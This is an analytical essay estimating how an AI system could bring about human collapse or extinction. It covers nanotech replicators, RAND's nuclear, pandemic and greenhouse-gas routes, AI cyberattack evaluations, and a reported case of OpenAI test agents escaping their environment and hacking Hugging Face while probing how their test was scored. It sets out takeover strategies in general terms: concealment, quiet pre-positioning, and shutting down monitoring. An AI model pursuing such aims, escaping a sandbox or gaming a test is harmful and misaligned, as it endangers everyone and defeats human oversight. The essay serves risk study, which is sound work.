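Waste heat would give little warning of this kind of attack. Building even 340,000 tonnes of machines, a tiny fraction of the biosphere, over a year at 100 MJ per kilogram would release heat at an average of about one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, spread across the world. If the machines ran on sunlight, they would add no heat. Freitas's warning system works against replicators that convert the biosphere, because they need so much energy. To find a small hidden stock, defenders would have to sample air, soil and people for the machines themselves, and they would have to know what to look for.

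Yudkowsky presents the example as a lower bound on what a very capable system could do, and he expects such a system to be at least that dangerous by some means. The one-second figure illustrates how complete a defeat could be. AI Impacts objected that an AI system which killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too. Yudkowsky's example already addresses this objection, because he supposes that the machines would first free the AI from needing human infrastructure. Whether they could do so depends on whether such machines are possible.

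### The dispute over building them

Drexler later stopped treating the runaway scenario as a practical concern. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that factories whose machinery does not copy itself are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture with atomic precision. The Institute of Physics announced it under the headline *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). A week later, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". He argued that nobody would have an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires, because a better product needs none of it. If he could start again, he would choose a duller name than "grey goo" and describe a machine about as mobile as a desktop printer.

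Drexler retreated less than the headline suggested. He still wrote that physical law does not forbid runaway replication, but he had stopped worrying about accidents and thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology while competing with one another. Freitas had also thought an accident highly unlikely, because a replicator able to eat the biosphere would take "a lengthy period of purposeful focused effort". These arguments about accidents do little to answer Yudkowsky, whose AI system makes replicators on purpose. A misaligned system might have the incentive to build them that Drexler thought people lacked, though the engineering would still be difficult and require time to prepare.

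Bacteria show that something microscopic can copy itself, but it is an open question whether anyone could build a replicator that is much tougher and able to feed on a much wider range of materials. Drexler had proposed using stiff, diamond-like materials. Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, expected computers to handle much of the design work but suspected that a small replicator made only of such materials might be impossible. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, was more favourable, judging that little in *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler's technical book, is "likely to be very wrong". The two judgements are compatible, because a book can be right about the physics of small bearings and robot arms even if nobody knows how to combine them into a machine that survives outdoors and reproduces.

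An essay published by Edge after Freitas's paper said that he and the computer scientist Bill Joy, who feared replicators, were debating a technology for which "even the word infancy would be premature". Nobody has yet built a replicator of the kind they discussed. According to a review at Fourmilab, Drexler drops the word "nanotechnology" in a later book in favor of "atomically precise manufacturing", in which machines assemble products from simple molecules according to digital instructions.

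Yudkowsky's case rests more on what intelligence can do without much experimenting than on the state of nanotechnology. He points out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's AI company DeepMind, needed only about a day of playing Go against itself to surpass everything people had learned about the game. He argues that something much more intelligent than people could also learn from much less evidence. There is a theoretical limit to how much it could learn, since one unpredictable yes-or-no answer can rule out at most half of the possibilities (weighted by how likely they are), but he thinks the limit is very high. Thirty such answers could in principle pick one design out of a billion. He adds that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that fewer do now that AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind system, has learned to predict protein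 shapes.

These examples support him less than they seem to. AlphaZero could easily play millions of games because the rules of Go are completely known and a computer can apply them perfectly. Nobody has a simulator that accurate for a new machine working in rain, soil or blood. AlphaFold 2 shows how much a good system can get out of old experiments, but it could not have worked without the well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Predicting a protein's shape is also a much smaller task than designing an unfamiliar machine that copies itself.

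An AI system, however, would start with the published results of every laboratory, and it could run many experiments in parallel. It could not do so when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If each round takes a week, thirty rounds take seven months and a thousand rounds take 19 years. Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently intelligent system would need very few rounds. Experienced laboratory scientists tend to expect many, because materials behave in ways that nobody predicted. No one has evidence about a mind of the kind he describes, so the preparation time in his estimate is uncertain. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* says that a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive, and that a system could succeed only by reasoning far beyond the problems it had trained on.

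## Killing every human with known technologies: the RAND study

In May 2025 RAND, an American research institute that helped shape nuclear strategy during the Cold War, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. The report examines whether an AI system could kill everyone using things like nuclear warheads, infectious diseases and greenhouse gases, which, unlike replicators, already exist. It uses "extinction" literally, so an attempt that left any survivors would count as a failure.

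Vermeer described the project in a Scientific American essay, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, but his team doubted that such figures help policymakers. They chose instead to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", which a single counterexample could refute. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for AI to kill everyone. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working out how an AI system could exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change to cause extinction, without considering whether it would try.

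This method produces reasons that other people can check, unlike a bare probability. But the word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, and examining three routes cannot rule out others. The team was also not trying to estimate timing. Vermeer's essay gives no preparation or execution time for any of the three routes, so any durations have to come from other evidence.

### Nuclear weapons

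Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer's team assumed that an AI system could launch them all. This is a generous assumption, because many are in storage or waiting for disposal, but the team still expected some people to survive.

By a rough calculation, the explosions alone would not be enough to kill everyone. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, or about 12,400 for each warhead. A one-megaton explosion, larger than most modern warheads produce, flattens ordinary houses over perhaps 150 to 200 square kilometres. If every warhead were that large, they could flatten between 1 and 2 per cent of the land. They would kill a far larger share of the population, because people are concentrated in cities, but most of the countryside would be outside the flattened areas.

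Survivors would then face fallout and a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Vermeer's team judged that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and that even explosions over the places with the most to burn would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. But *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today, so a nuclear winter could be milder than the one that followed the meteor and still be very hard to live through.

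Other experts are less confident that anyone would survive. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war, with the famine that could follow it, as a possible cause of human extinction within 75 years, according to UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*. The likelihood "remains low", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). The 75 years refer to when such a war might happen, not how long people would take to die. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, told an earlier panel that extinction would take "more and bigger bombs", but The Debrief also quotes him as saying that a country could apparently build a big enough arsenal if it really wanted to. Building one would add years of preparation. The United States took just over two decades to go from its first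 bomb to its peak of about 31,000 warheads.

With today's weapons, the execution time to collapse could be short. A nuclear attack could be over within a day, and the worst of the hunger would come over the following months and years. If RAND is right, a nuclear war would leave survivors, so no execution time applies to extinction.

The preparation time depends mostly on people. The report describes three ways AI might bring about a nuclear launch, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI system might deceive the people who make those decisions, through political messages or false technical data. Or it might take control of the weapons through computer networks, if safeguards had become weak. Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports RAND's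 finding that safeguards in command systems prevent AI from causing a launch "at present".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a similar point in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), a September 2026 article that Scripps News carried. She says that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that the worm that damaged Iran's had to get in on a USB drive. Being offline gives little protection against the danger Munroe saw, a machine that misleads officers. No one can estimate how many months the preparation would take, because it could end when one government decides to automate, or it could never end.

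### Disease

A disease can spread without anyone aiming it at each person, so Vermeer's team took this route more seriously. They began with how many people it would leave alive. If P is the population, e the share who catch the disease and d the share of those people who die, the number of survivors is

S = P × (1 − e × d)

With 8.2 billion people, all of them infected, the results are:

| Share of infected people who die | Survivors |
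|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

Vermeer considered a disease that kills 99.99 per cent of humanity, which would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so even without killing everyone, a single disease would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of humanity to prevent a recovery.

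These totals overstate how well the survivors would do. If 99.99 per cent of people died, a city of a million would have about a hundred left, most of them strangers to one another, with no working water supply. According to the report, a small remaining population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. Extinction might come generations later, from a drought or a volcanic eruption unrelated to the attack.

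The formula also shows that a disease's reach can matter more than its deadliness. If one person in a thousand never catches it, 8.2 million people survive even if it kills everyone it infects. Vermeer's team thought a combination of engineered diseases could probably come close to 100 per cent lethality, and that AI could help to spread them quickly around the world. They thought the main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they heard about the outbreak. Several Pacific island countries kept Covid-19 out for more than a year by closing their borders. People in such places would also keep their families, boats and fields, so they would have a much better chance than a hundred strangers in a city where everyone else had died.

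An attacker would therefore have to find these communities and kill them in some other way. The report doesn't settle whether an AI system could do that. The researchers could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, or rule it out. Vermeer's essay is a little firmer and calls pandemics "a plausible extinction threat".

The pandemic could spread quickly, as Covid-19 reached most countries within about three months of the first reports. The attacker would then have to search for isolated survivors, and the study doesn't estimate how long this would take. RAND expected that, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI system that still needed human engineers might therefore have only weeks or months to search every island and mountain valley. The machines in *AI 2027* don't face this limit, because they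 already have a robot economy when they release a disease.

The time needed to prepare the attack, including designing the disease, making it and getting it into position, is also unknown. In the report's scenario, people do this work. According to the Los Angeles Times, humans, not an autonomous AI system, also oversee the biological attack and carry it out.

### Greenhouse gases

The team thought that speeding up ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people would move to cooler places, as far as the poles if necessary. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. Vermeer wrote that a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave nowhere on Earth where people could live. Isolation, which was the obstacle to killing everyone with disease, gives no protection against a change in the whole atmosphere.

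RAND called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as quoted in The Sociable. RAND added that it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in bringing it about.

The only duration Vermeer gives is the hundreds or thousands of years that the gases stay in the air, which is how long the heating could last. The preparation time depends on the rate of production. Making 300 megatons would take 300 years at one megaton a year, 30 years at ten and three years at a hundred. Vermeer notes that the total is less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year. A large industry could therefore make that much, but plastics took about seventy years to grow from a couple of megatons a year to more than 400.

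Such an industry would be difficult to hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists noticed from air samples that someone was again making a banned industrial gas, and they later traced much of it to one region. The extra emissions were roughly ten thousand tonnes a year, about 1/30,000 of a 300-megaton stock. Even small leaks from the factories could therefore reveal the plan, if people still ran the monitoring stations and believed the readings.

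After a release, extinction would probably take years at the very least, and it could take decades, because the oceans warm slowly and people would retreat towards the poles as other places became too hot. Vermeer's test was whether any natural refuge would be left, but heating already keeps people alive through the winter in Antarctic stations. Cooled shelters could likewise keep some people alive on a hot planet until the power or food ran out, and nobody has estimated how long that would be.

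### Four capabilities

From the three routes, the team identified four things an AI system would need to succeed. It would have to adopt human extinction as an aim and gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. Finally, it would have to keep running without people, because killing the survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. Vermeer wrote that an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. He also thought somebody could plausibly build an AI system with all of them, perhaps without intending to.

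The ability to survive without humans would probably take the longest of the requirements to meet. Machines would need it only after the attack, but they would have to build the power stations, factories and robots beforehand, so the time this takes counts as preparation. An AI system could perhaps deceive people within days, but it couldn't build a chip industry that fast.

But the last requirement may not apply to every route. According to The Sociable, RAND gave only three minimum capabilities for the greenhouse gas route: large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the aim of extinction. Once released, the gases would keep heating the planet even if every computer stopped. An AI system that placed no value on its own survival might therefore skip the slowest part of the preparation, although it would still need people to keep the factories running until production was finished.

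The need for a deliberate aim is the most disputed of the four requirements. RAND includes it because none of its scenarios could happen by accident, which is convincing for those scenarios. But Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Brown that AI systems indifferent to people, with any goal that more computers would help them achieve, would by default make the world uninhabitable for humans. Vermeer's team didn't study that route, so their first requirement isn't evidence against it.

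Present systems seem to fall short on the other three. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also reports recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, so the gap may be narrower for concealment and access than for survival without people.

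### If the machine is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, answered the study a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objected that RAND had no reason to limit a superintelligence to three fields, and that the study had the order of events wrong. It argued that those who seize power rarely begin by killing everybody. They defeat enough of the opposition to take control, and afterwards they can kill the rest "by any means and over any timespan". A commenter defending the article wrote that there is "no hurry", because humans would probably not regain control once they had lost it, and the AI system would have billions of years.

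The article's example is the Netherlands in 1940. The Dutch army surrendered on the fifth day of the German invasion, after bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. They were a little over 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million people, nearly the same share that would survive Vermeer's hypothetical disease. By this reasoning, a machine could gain control with a tiny fraction of the killing that RAND assumed, and the displacement could be quick.

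The occupation that followed supports the argument more strongly than the bombing does. The Germans murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews, more than 100,000 people, using Dutch population registers to find them. Control of the country gave the occupiers time, records and local helpers, and they killed far more people than their bombs had.

The reply assumes that the conqueror would stay in control and that people would surrender. In the Dutch case, the occupation lasted five years and ended because armies from outside defeated Germany. An AI system that ruled the whole world would have no human armies outside its territory, but it might have rival AI systems, faults of its own or a power supply that still needed human engineers. The Dutch surrendered to prevent more bombing, but a population that knew it was going to die would have less reason to give up, so an AI system that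 planned extermination would have to hide the plan even after it had won.

One reader objected that the article had changed the terms of the argument, since losing control doesn't make nuclear weapons deadlier. It's true that twelve thousand warheads would destroy the same area whoever commanded them, but control would remove many of the practical obstacles RAND relied on. A ruler could close the monitoring stations that would detect the gases, and it could search for isolated communities one at a time over a century. The number of people who survived any one attack would matter much less, because the attacker could return to the same places every year.

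How much control the machine has therefore matters a great deal. RAND's later report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for a milder situation, in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system adequately, and recommends emergency plans for it. A system in that position has a strong reason to hurry, because people are still trying to shut it down. It can take its time only once nobody can resist, and the dangerous part, for both the machine and people, is the period before it reaches that point.

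The "no hurry" argument gives a time to displacement but not to extinction. The upper limit for extinction is about one billion years, because the brightening Sun will probably have made the Earth too hot for people by then. Patient machine rulers might also never kill the remaining humans. If those humans were no threat and used little that the machines wanted, the machines would kill them only if that were a goal in itself.

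### The argument over laboratories

The dispute about disease came up again in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, when Brown asked several people how software could kill 8.3 billion humans. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, stressed how hard the laboratory work would be. He compared it to building with Lego without instructions, where the order, temperature and surroundings must all be right and one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. If it were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too. He added that plans for chemical weapons are already on the internet, and that laws and controls on supplies keep such weapons from being everywhere.

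Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who worked on *AI 2027*, answered that an AI system could get a person to do the work. Many scientists already ask AI models which experiments to run, and he found it easy to imagine a much smarter model tricking one of them into making and releasing a virus. Soares thought the system might not need to trick anyone, because it could use an automated biological laboratory.

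The difficulty Xing describes would mainly lengthen the preparation. If most attempts fail, an attacker needs more of them, and each one takes time and creates another chance of discovery. The difficulty would prevent the attack only if the attacker ran out of time or somebody stopped it. Xing's comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a drug, unlike a weapon, has to help people without harming them. However, the weapon would have to reach every human being, which no drug has ever had to do.

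The controls on supplies are better evidence, because they have worked against real people with bad intentions. They have mostly been tested against small groups, though, and chemical weapons are rare partly because few people want to use them. Larsen's deceived scientist might pass the checks, since the scientist would have a proper job, a licensed laboratory and an innocent explanation. AI companies can also block dangerous requests, but only those they recognise, and only on models they run. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, the Los Angeles Times reported.

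Soares considers such details irrelevant, because a system able to improve itself would find methods that people cannot imagine. Xing called such arguments "handwaving" and wanted a chain of physical evidence before anyone based laws on them. It is hard to estimate how long extinction would take without that evidence, because the estimate depends on the method used. Larsen's example is at least specific enough to test against RAND's arithmetic. A deceived scientist might start a terrible pandemic, but neither Larsen nor Soares told Brown how the AI system would then reach the people on an island that had closed its harbour.

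## An attack through computer networks: how fast it could come and how long people would last

RAND's three routes require missiles, germs or chemical plants. AI agents could do great harm without any of these by disabling the power stations, waterworks and payment systems that people depend on, which would lead to hunger and thirst. Munroe left these systems out of his inventory of hostile machines.

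Researchers have begun to measure how long agents need to break into a network, but how long people would survive afterwards is much less certain. The best-known figure, that up to 90 per cent of Americans would be dead within a year, comes from one exchange at a congressional hearing.

### How fast agents break into networks

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take people 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and that no earlier model had completed it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10. The 20-hour estimate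 indicates how hard the attack is for people, not how long the model took.

Nobody was defending this network, its security was weak, and the model started with access to it. Setting off an alarm had no consequences, so an attacker could try again. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is 1 − 0.7^7, or about 92 per cent. A company with alert security staff might well stop the attacker after the first failed attempt.

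AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the simulated network as having stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved the simulation in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against such use.

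GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

Software can attack many networks at once, so the total time need not grow with the number of targets. If GPT-6.2 Astra did as well against 10,000 real networks, the whole operation would cost about $1.7 million, and with enough computers half the networks would be compromised within about 15 hours. An attacker could also break in quietly over several months and disable everything at a chosen moment. The execution time would then be minutes because the preparation would already be done, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, where execution takes a second.

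Some real networks would be harder to break into. Zero Energy's computers had automatic security software, but no human or AI security team responded to attacks. The computers lacked the latest updates, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models also needed to obtain only one administrator's credential. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AI would therefore break into some real networks faster than it did Zero Energy and fail to break into others, but nobody has measured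 how many of each there are.

Breaking into a company's computers is also different from stopping its machinery. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a separate seven-step AISI simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs pumps and turbines. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office network and never properly tried the industrial part. The newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

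In October the security company Frenos tested whether ten models could plan attacks on such systems. Three produced a complete plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, but three others that the researchers counted among the most advanced did so in only 18 to 32 per cent (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). Frenos gave the models information about the targets, and nobody carried out the plans. The company didn't name the models, so other researchers can't check the result.

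All these figures may soon be out of date. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by how long human experts would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the models it tested that spring exceeded both trends.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

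One attack by AI agents has already reached a real company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI gave the dates in its technical report of August 2026:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents get out of the test environment and onto the internet |
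| 11 to 13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 | OpenAI links it to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

The intrusion lasted three days, and OpenAI began to contain it a week after it ended. Earlier, on 27 June, an alert had led OpenAI's staff to unexpected activity in a test of the same kind, and they decided not to stop it. If agents can finish an intrusion in three days and their operator needs nine days to notice and act on it, the operator can't be relied on to interrupt them.

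Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on their six days on site at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety group. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they counted about 1,200 agents that communicated with one another although they were supposed to work in isolation, and about 700 of these took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to find out how the test was scored. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the count doesn't cover earlier activity.

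The case shows that hundreds of agents can work together against a real target without being told to. It is weaker evidence about the scenario in this section, because the agents damaged nothing physical and weren't trying to put Hugging Face out of action. They also ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products. And Hugging Face is a software company, whereas engineers at an electricity company can often run equipment by hand.

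Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further in September 2026, warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, a Romanian report based on a Financial Times article. He seems to have been forecasting when agents might gain this ability, not how long they would take to use it. Robert Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, told the Financial Times that the danger is less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most realise. He was thinking mainly of governments and criminals who use AI, and he regards talk of catastrophe as a distraction from them.

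### From a break-in to a blackout

A large attack might be hard to recognise at first. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, several banks, American air traffic and the National Security Agency, and many people suspected hostile AI. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* found no sign of a single cause. Some failures happened because organisations were rushing to install fixes for flaws that AI tools had discovered.

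Defenders might similarly cause some of the disruption an attacker wants. Emerson Brooking, a security researcher, expects a major attack to "look boring, at least at first", as staff take more and more systems offline as a precaution (Skinner, 2026, *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*).

Recovering from an attack takes much longer than breaking in. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026) says that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes, while electricity companies take months to recover. Siemens Energy, the equipment maker that wrote the article, has a commercial interest in alarming those companies, but the difference is plausible because engineers may have to inspect or replace equipment at hundreds of sites.

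The longest confirmed blackout from a network attack lasted no more than six hours. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and crews drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand. This defence works against any attacker that exists only as software, because it can't reach a switch that an engineer has disconnected from the network. It doesn't work if the attack has wrecked the equipment, as a worm did at a nuclear plant in Iran.

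The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, has considered a cyberattack that leaves 100 million Americans without power for a week and costs $100 billion. Snyder's alarmist blog post *Time To Get Prepared?* relays this scenario but concedes that one attack would not black out the whole country, because separate regions run their own parts of the grid. The cost figures for Zero Energy suggest that agents could attack every region at once. But to black out the whole country, they would have to succeed in every region and keep succeeding while thousands of engineers tried to restore power.

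### The claim that nine in ten would die

The 90 per cent figure assumes that the power stays off for about a year. It was originally an estimate for a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, but most of the deaths would come from the loss of electricity, so it would also apply to a network attack that kept the power off for as long.

The claim entered the official record on 10 July 2008, at the hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2008). Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman who had led the effort to create the EMP Commission, asked the witness, commission chairman William Graham, whether a forthcoming novel in which 90 per cent of Americans are dead after a year was realistic. Graham thought the figure was in the right range. He said there was no experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure, and reasoned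 that a basically rural economy could support perhaps a tenth of that population.

The novel was *One Second After* by William Forstchen. In 2017 *Popular Mechanics* wrote that the figure had come straight out of science fiction, and Forstchen called the article "fake news", according to NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site. The magazine was right about how the figure came up at the hearing. It was less fair to Graham, who gave his own reason, though he relied on a comparison with the past and did not calculate who would die and when.

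Later accounts made the claim sound firmer. TheBlaze's *For the Record* (2016) presented the 90 per cent as the commission's own estimate. According to POWER Magazine, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee that there were two estimates, two thirds and 90 per cent, and that the commission's 2008 report dealt with the matter "briefly". The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, which supports the commission, sums up its reports with a much vaguer figure, "millions".

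The result of Graham's comparison depends on the year chosen. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, roughly a tenth of its 2008 population. In 1900, when hardly any homes had electricity, it had 76 million, a quarter of the 2008 figure. By about 1915 it had 100 million, or a third. Comparing with 1915 gives Woolsey's lower estimate, that two thirds would die, and comparing with 1860 gives the higher one.

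None of these years is a good match. Americans in 1900 had horses, wells, coal-fired railways and many farmers, which a modern city couldn't recreate within weeks. But people today have better seed, tens of millions of vehicles, and generators and solar panels that a network attack would leave mostly undamaged.

Peter Pry, who worked for the commission, argued that without electricity 90 per cent of the population would probably die within one or two years, because there would be no pumps to irrigate crops and the country has only 30 days of food in reserve, according to CBN News' *Novelist, Expert Says Potential Nuclear EMP Attack Isn't Just Fiction*.

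The 30 days can't include all the grain in the country. American farms and silos usually hold more than 250 million tonnes of maize after the autumn harvest. A person could get a year's calories from about 230 kilograms of it, so 340 million people would need

340,000,000 × 230 kg ≈ 78 million tonnes a year

and the stock would last about three years. Just before the harvest, when some 40 million tonnes remain, it would last about six months. Most of this maize normally goes into animal feed or ethanol, and most of it is in the Midwest, far from the big coastal cities. Whether people starved would depend largely on whether lorries and trains could still get fuel, which an estimate based on food reserves alone leaves out.

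How long the power would stay off is just as uncertain. Bartlett thought a pulse could destroy 100 to 200 large transformers and keep the grid down for a year or more. EPRI, the electricity industry's institute, concluded in 2019 that even a high-altitude explosion would probably black out a region, not the whole country, and would damage few transformers. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear policy expert, told Connecticut Public (2017) that the pulse is real but there is no reason to expect a "Hunger Games scenario". William Banks, a law professor, told Skinner to expect "days or weeks" without power after a successful cyberattack on part of the grid.

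In 2018 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a panel that advised the US government, studied a power cut "beyond modern experience". According to Skinner, it found that too little is known about how long different services could run without electricity, and how the failure of one would affect the rest. For example, a hospital with priority for power could still have to close because it had no water.

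### What real blackouts have done

No large country has lost its electricity for a year, but there have been long regional blackouts and short national ones.

| Blackout | People or customers affected | Length | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, 2015 (cyberattack) | 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | None reported |
| North-eastern US and Ontario, 2003 | About 50 million people | Up to 4 days | About 90 in New York City |
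| Texas, 2021 (winter storm) | More than 4.5 million homes and businesses | Up to 4 days | 246 by the official count |
| Venezuela, 2019 | Most of the country | About a week | Dozens, by unofficial counts |
| Puerto Rico, from September 2017 (hurricane) | 3.3 million people | About 11 months for the last homes | About 3,000 in the first six months |

Puerto Rico's blackout is the closest real case to the imagined year without power. The 3,000 deaths there, which include those the hurricane caused in other ways, were about 0.09 per cent of the population, roughly a thousandth of the 90 per cent claimed.

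The comparison isn't quite fair to Graham, because Puerto Rico had help. Ships brought food, fuel and generators, mainland crews helped rebuild the lines, and about 200,000 people left the island. Many districts got their power back months before the last homes did. If every country lost its electricity at once, nobody could send help and there would be nowhere better to go. Puerto Rico's experience therefore shows that people can live for months without a grid if supplies still arrive, but it is little evidence of what would happen without those supplies.

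Once supplies stop, events follow a fairly predictable order. People who depend on ventilators or dialysis are in danger within hours or days. City water pressure fails once the tanks are empty and the pumps' generators run out of fuel. A person lives only a few days without water, so people drink from rivers and ponds, which spreads disease, especially where sewage pumps have stopped. Starvation usually kills in one to two months. A large city with no electricity and no deliveries could therefore collapse within a few weeks, and most of its deaths would come in the first few months.

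Villages with hand pumps and their own crops could last indefinitely. Roughly 700 million people already live without electricity, and although many of them buy fuel, medicine or fertiliser from the industrial world, losing the grid wouldn't kill them all. Extending Graham's comparison to the whole world gives about 1.6 billion survivors, which was the world's population in 1900 and is a fifth of today's. This estimate is very rough, but even if it were ten times too high, 160 million people would survive. An attack that only switched things off could cause collapse but not extinction, so it has no execution time to extinction.

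### The attacker needs the grid too

AI agents run in data centres, and a large data centre can use as much electricity as a city. If the grid fails, batteries keep the computers running for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Operators commonly store enough diesel to run the generators for one to three days.

After that, somebody has to bring more. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per litre, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts needs

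2,400,000 kWh a day ÷ 4 kWh per litre = 600,000 litres a day

or about twenty tanker lorries. A one-gigawatt site would need about two hundred. The drivers, depots and refineries would be in the same blackout. Most of the attacker's computers would therefore stop within days, while nearly everyone in the countryside and most people in the cities were still alive. The equipment that carries internet traffic needs power as well, so the surviving copies might lose contact with one another and with the systems they were attacking.

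An attacker could try to spare the parts of the grid that supply its own computers, but people use those parts too. The world's largest cluster of data centres is in northern Virginia, within an hour's drive of the Pentagon, and keeping it running would probably also keep the power on for many of the people best able to shut it down. They would also know to look in the places that still had power. Sparing one area is technically awkward too, because supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment, and a sudden failure in a neighbouring area can bring down the rest.

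Some data centres have their own gas turbines, which would help while gas kept arriving. In Texas in 2021, power cuts stopped equipment at gas wells and pipelines, and power stations then ran short of gas. Solar panels with large batteries would depend less on outside supplies, but building enough of them takes years, and people or machines would have to repair them. A system that intended to survive would therefore need years of preparation, even though the attack itself might take hours.

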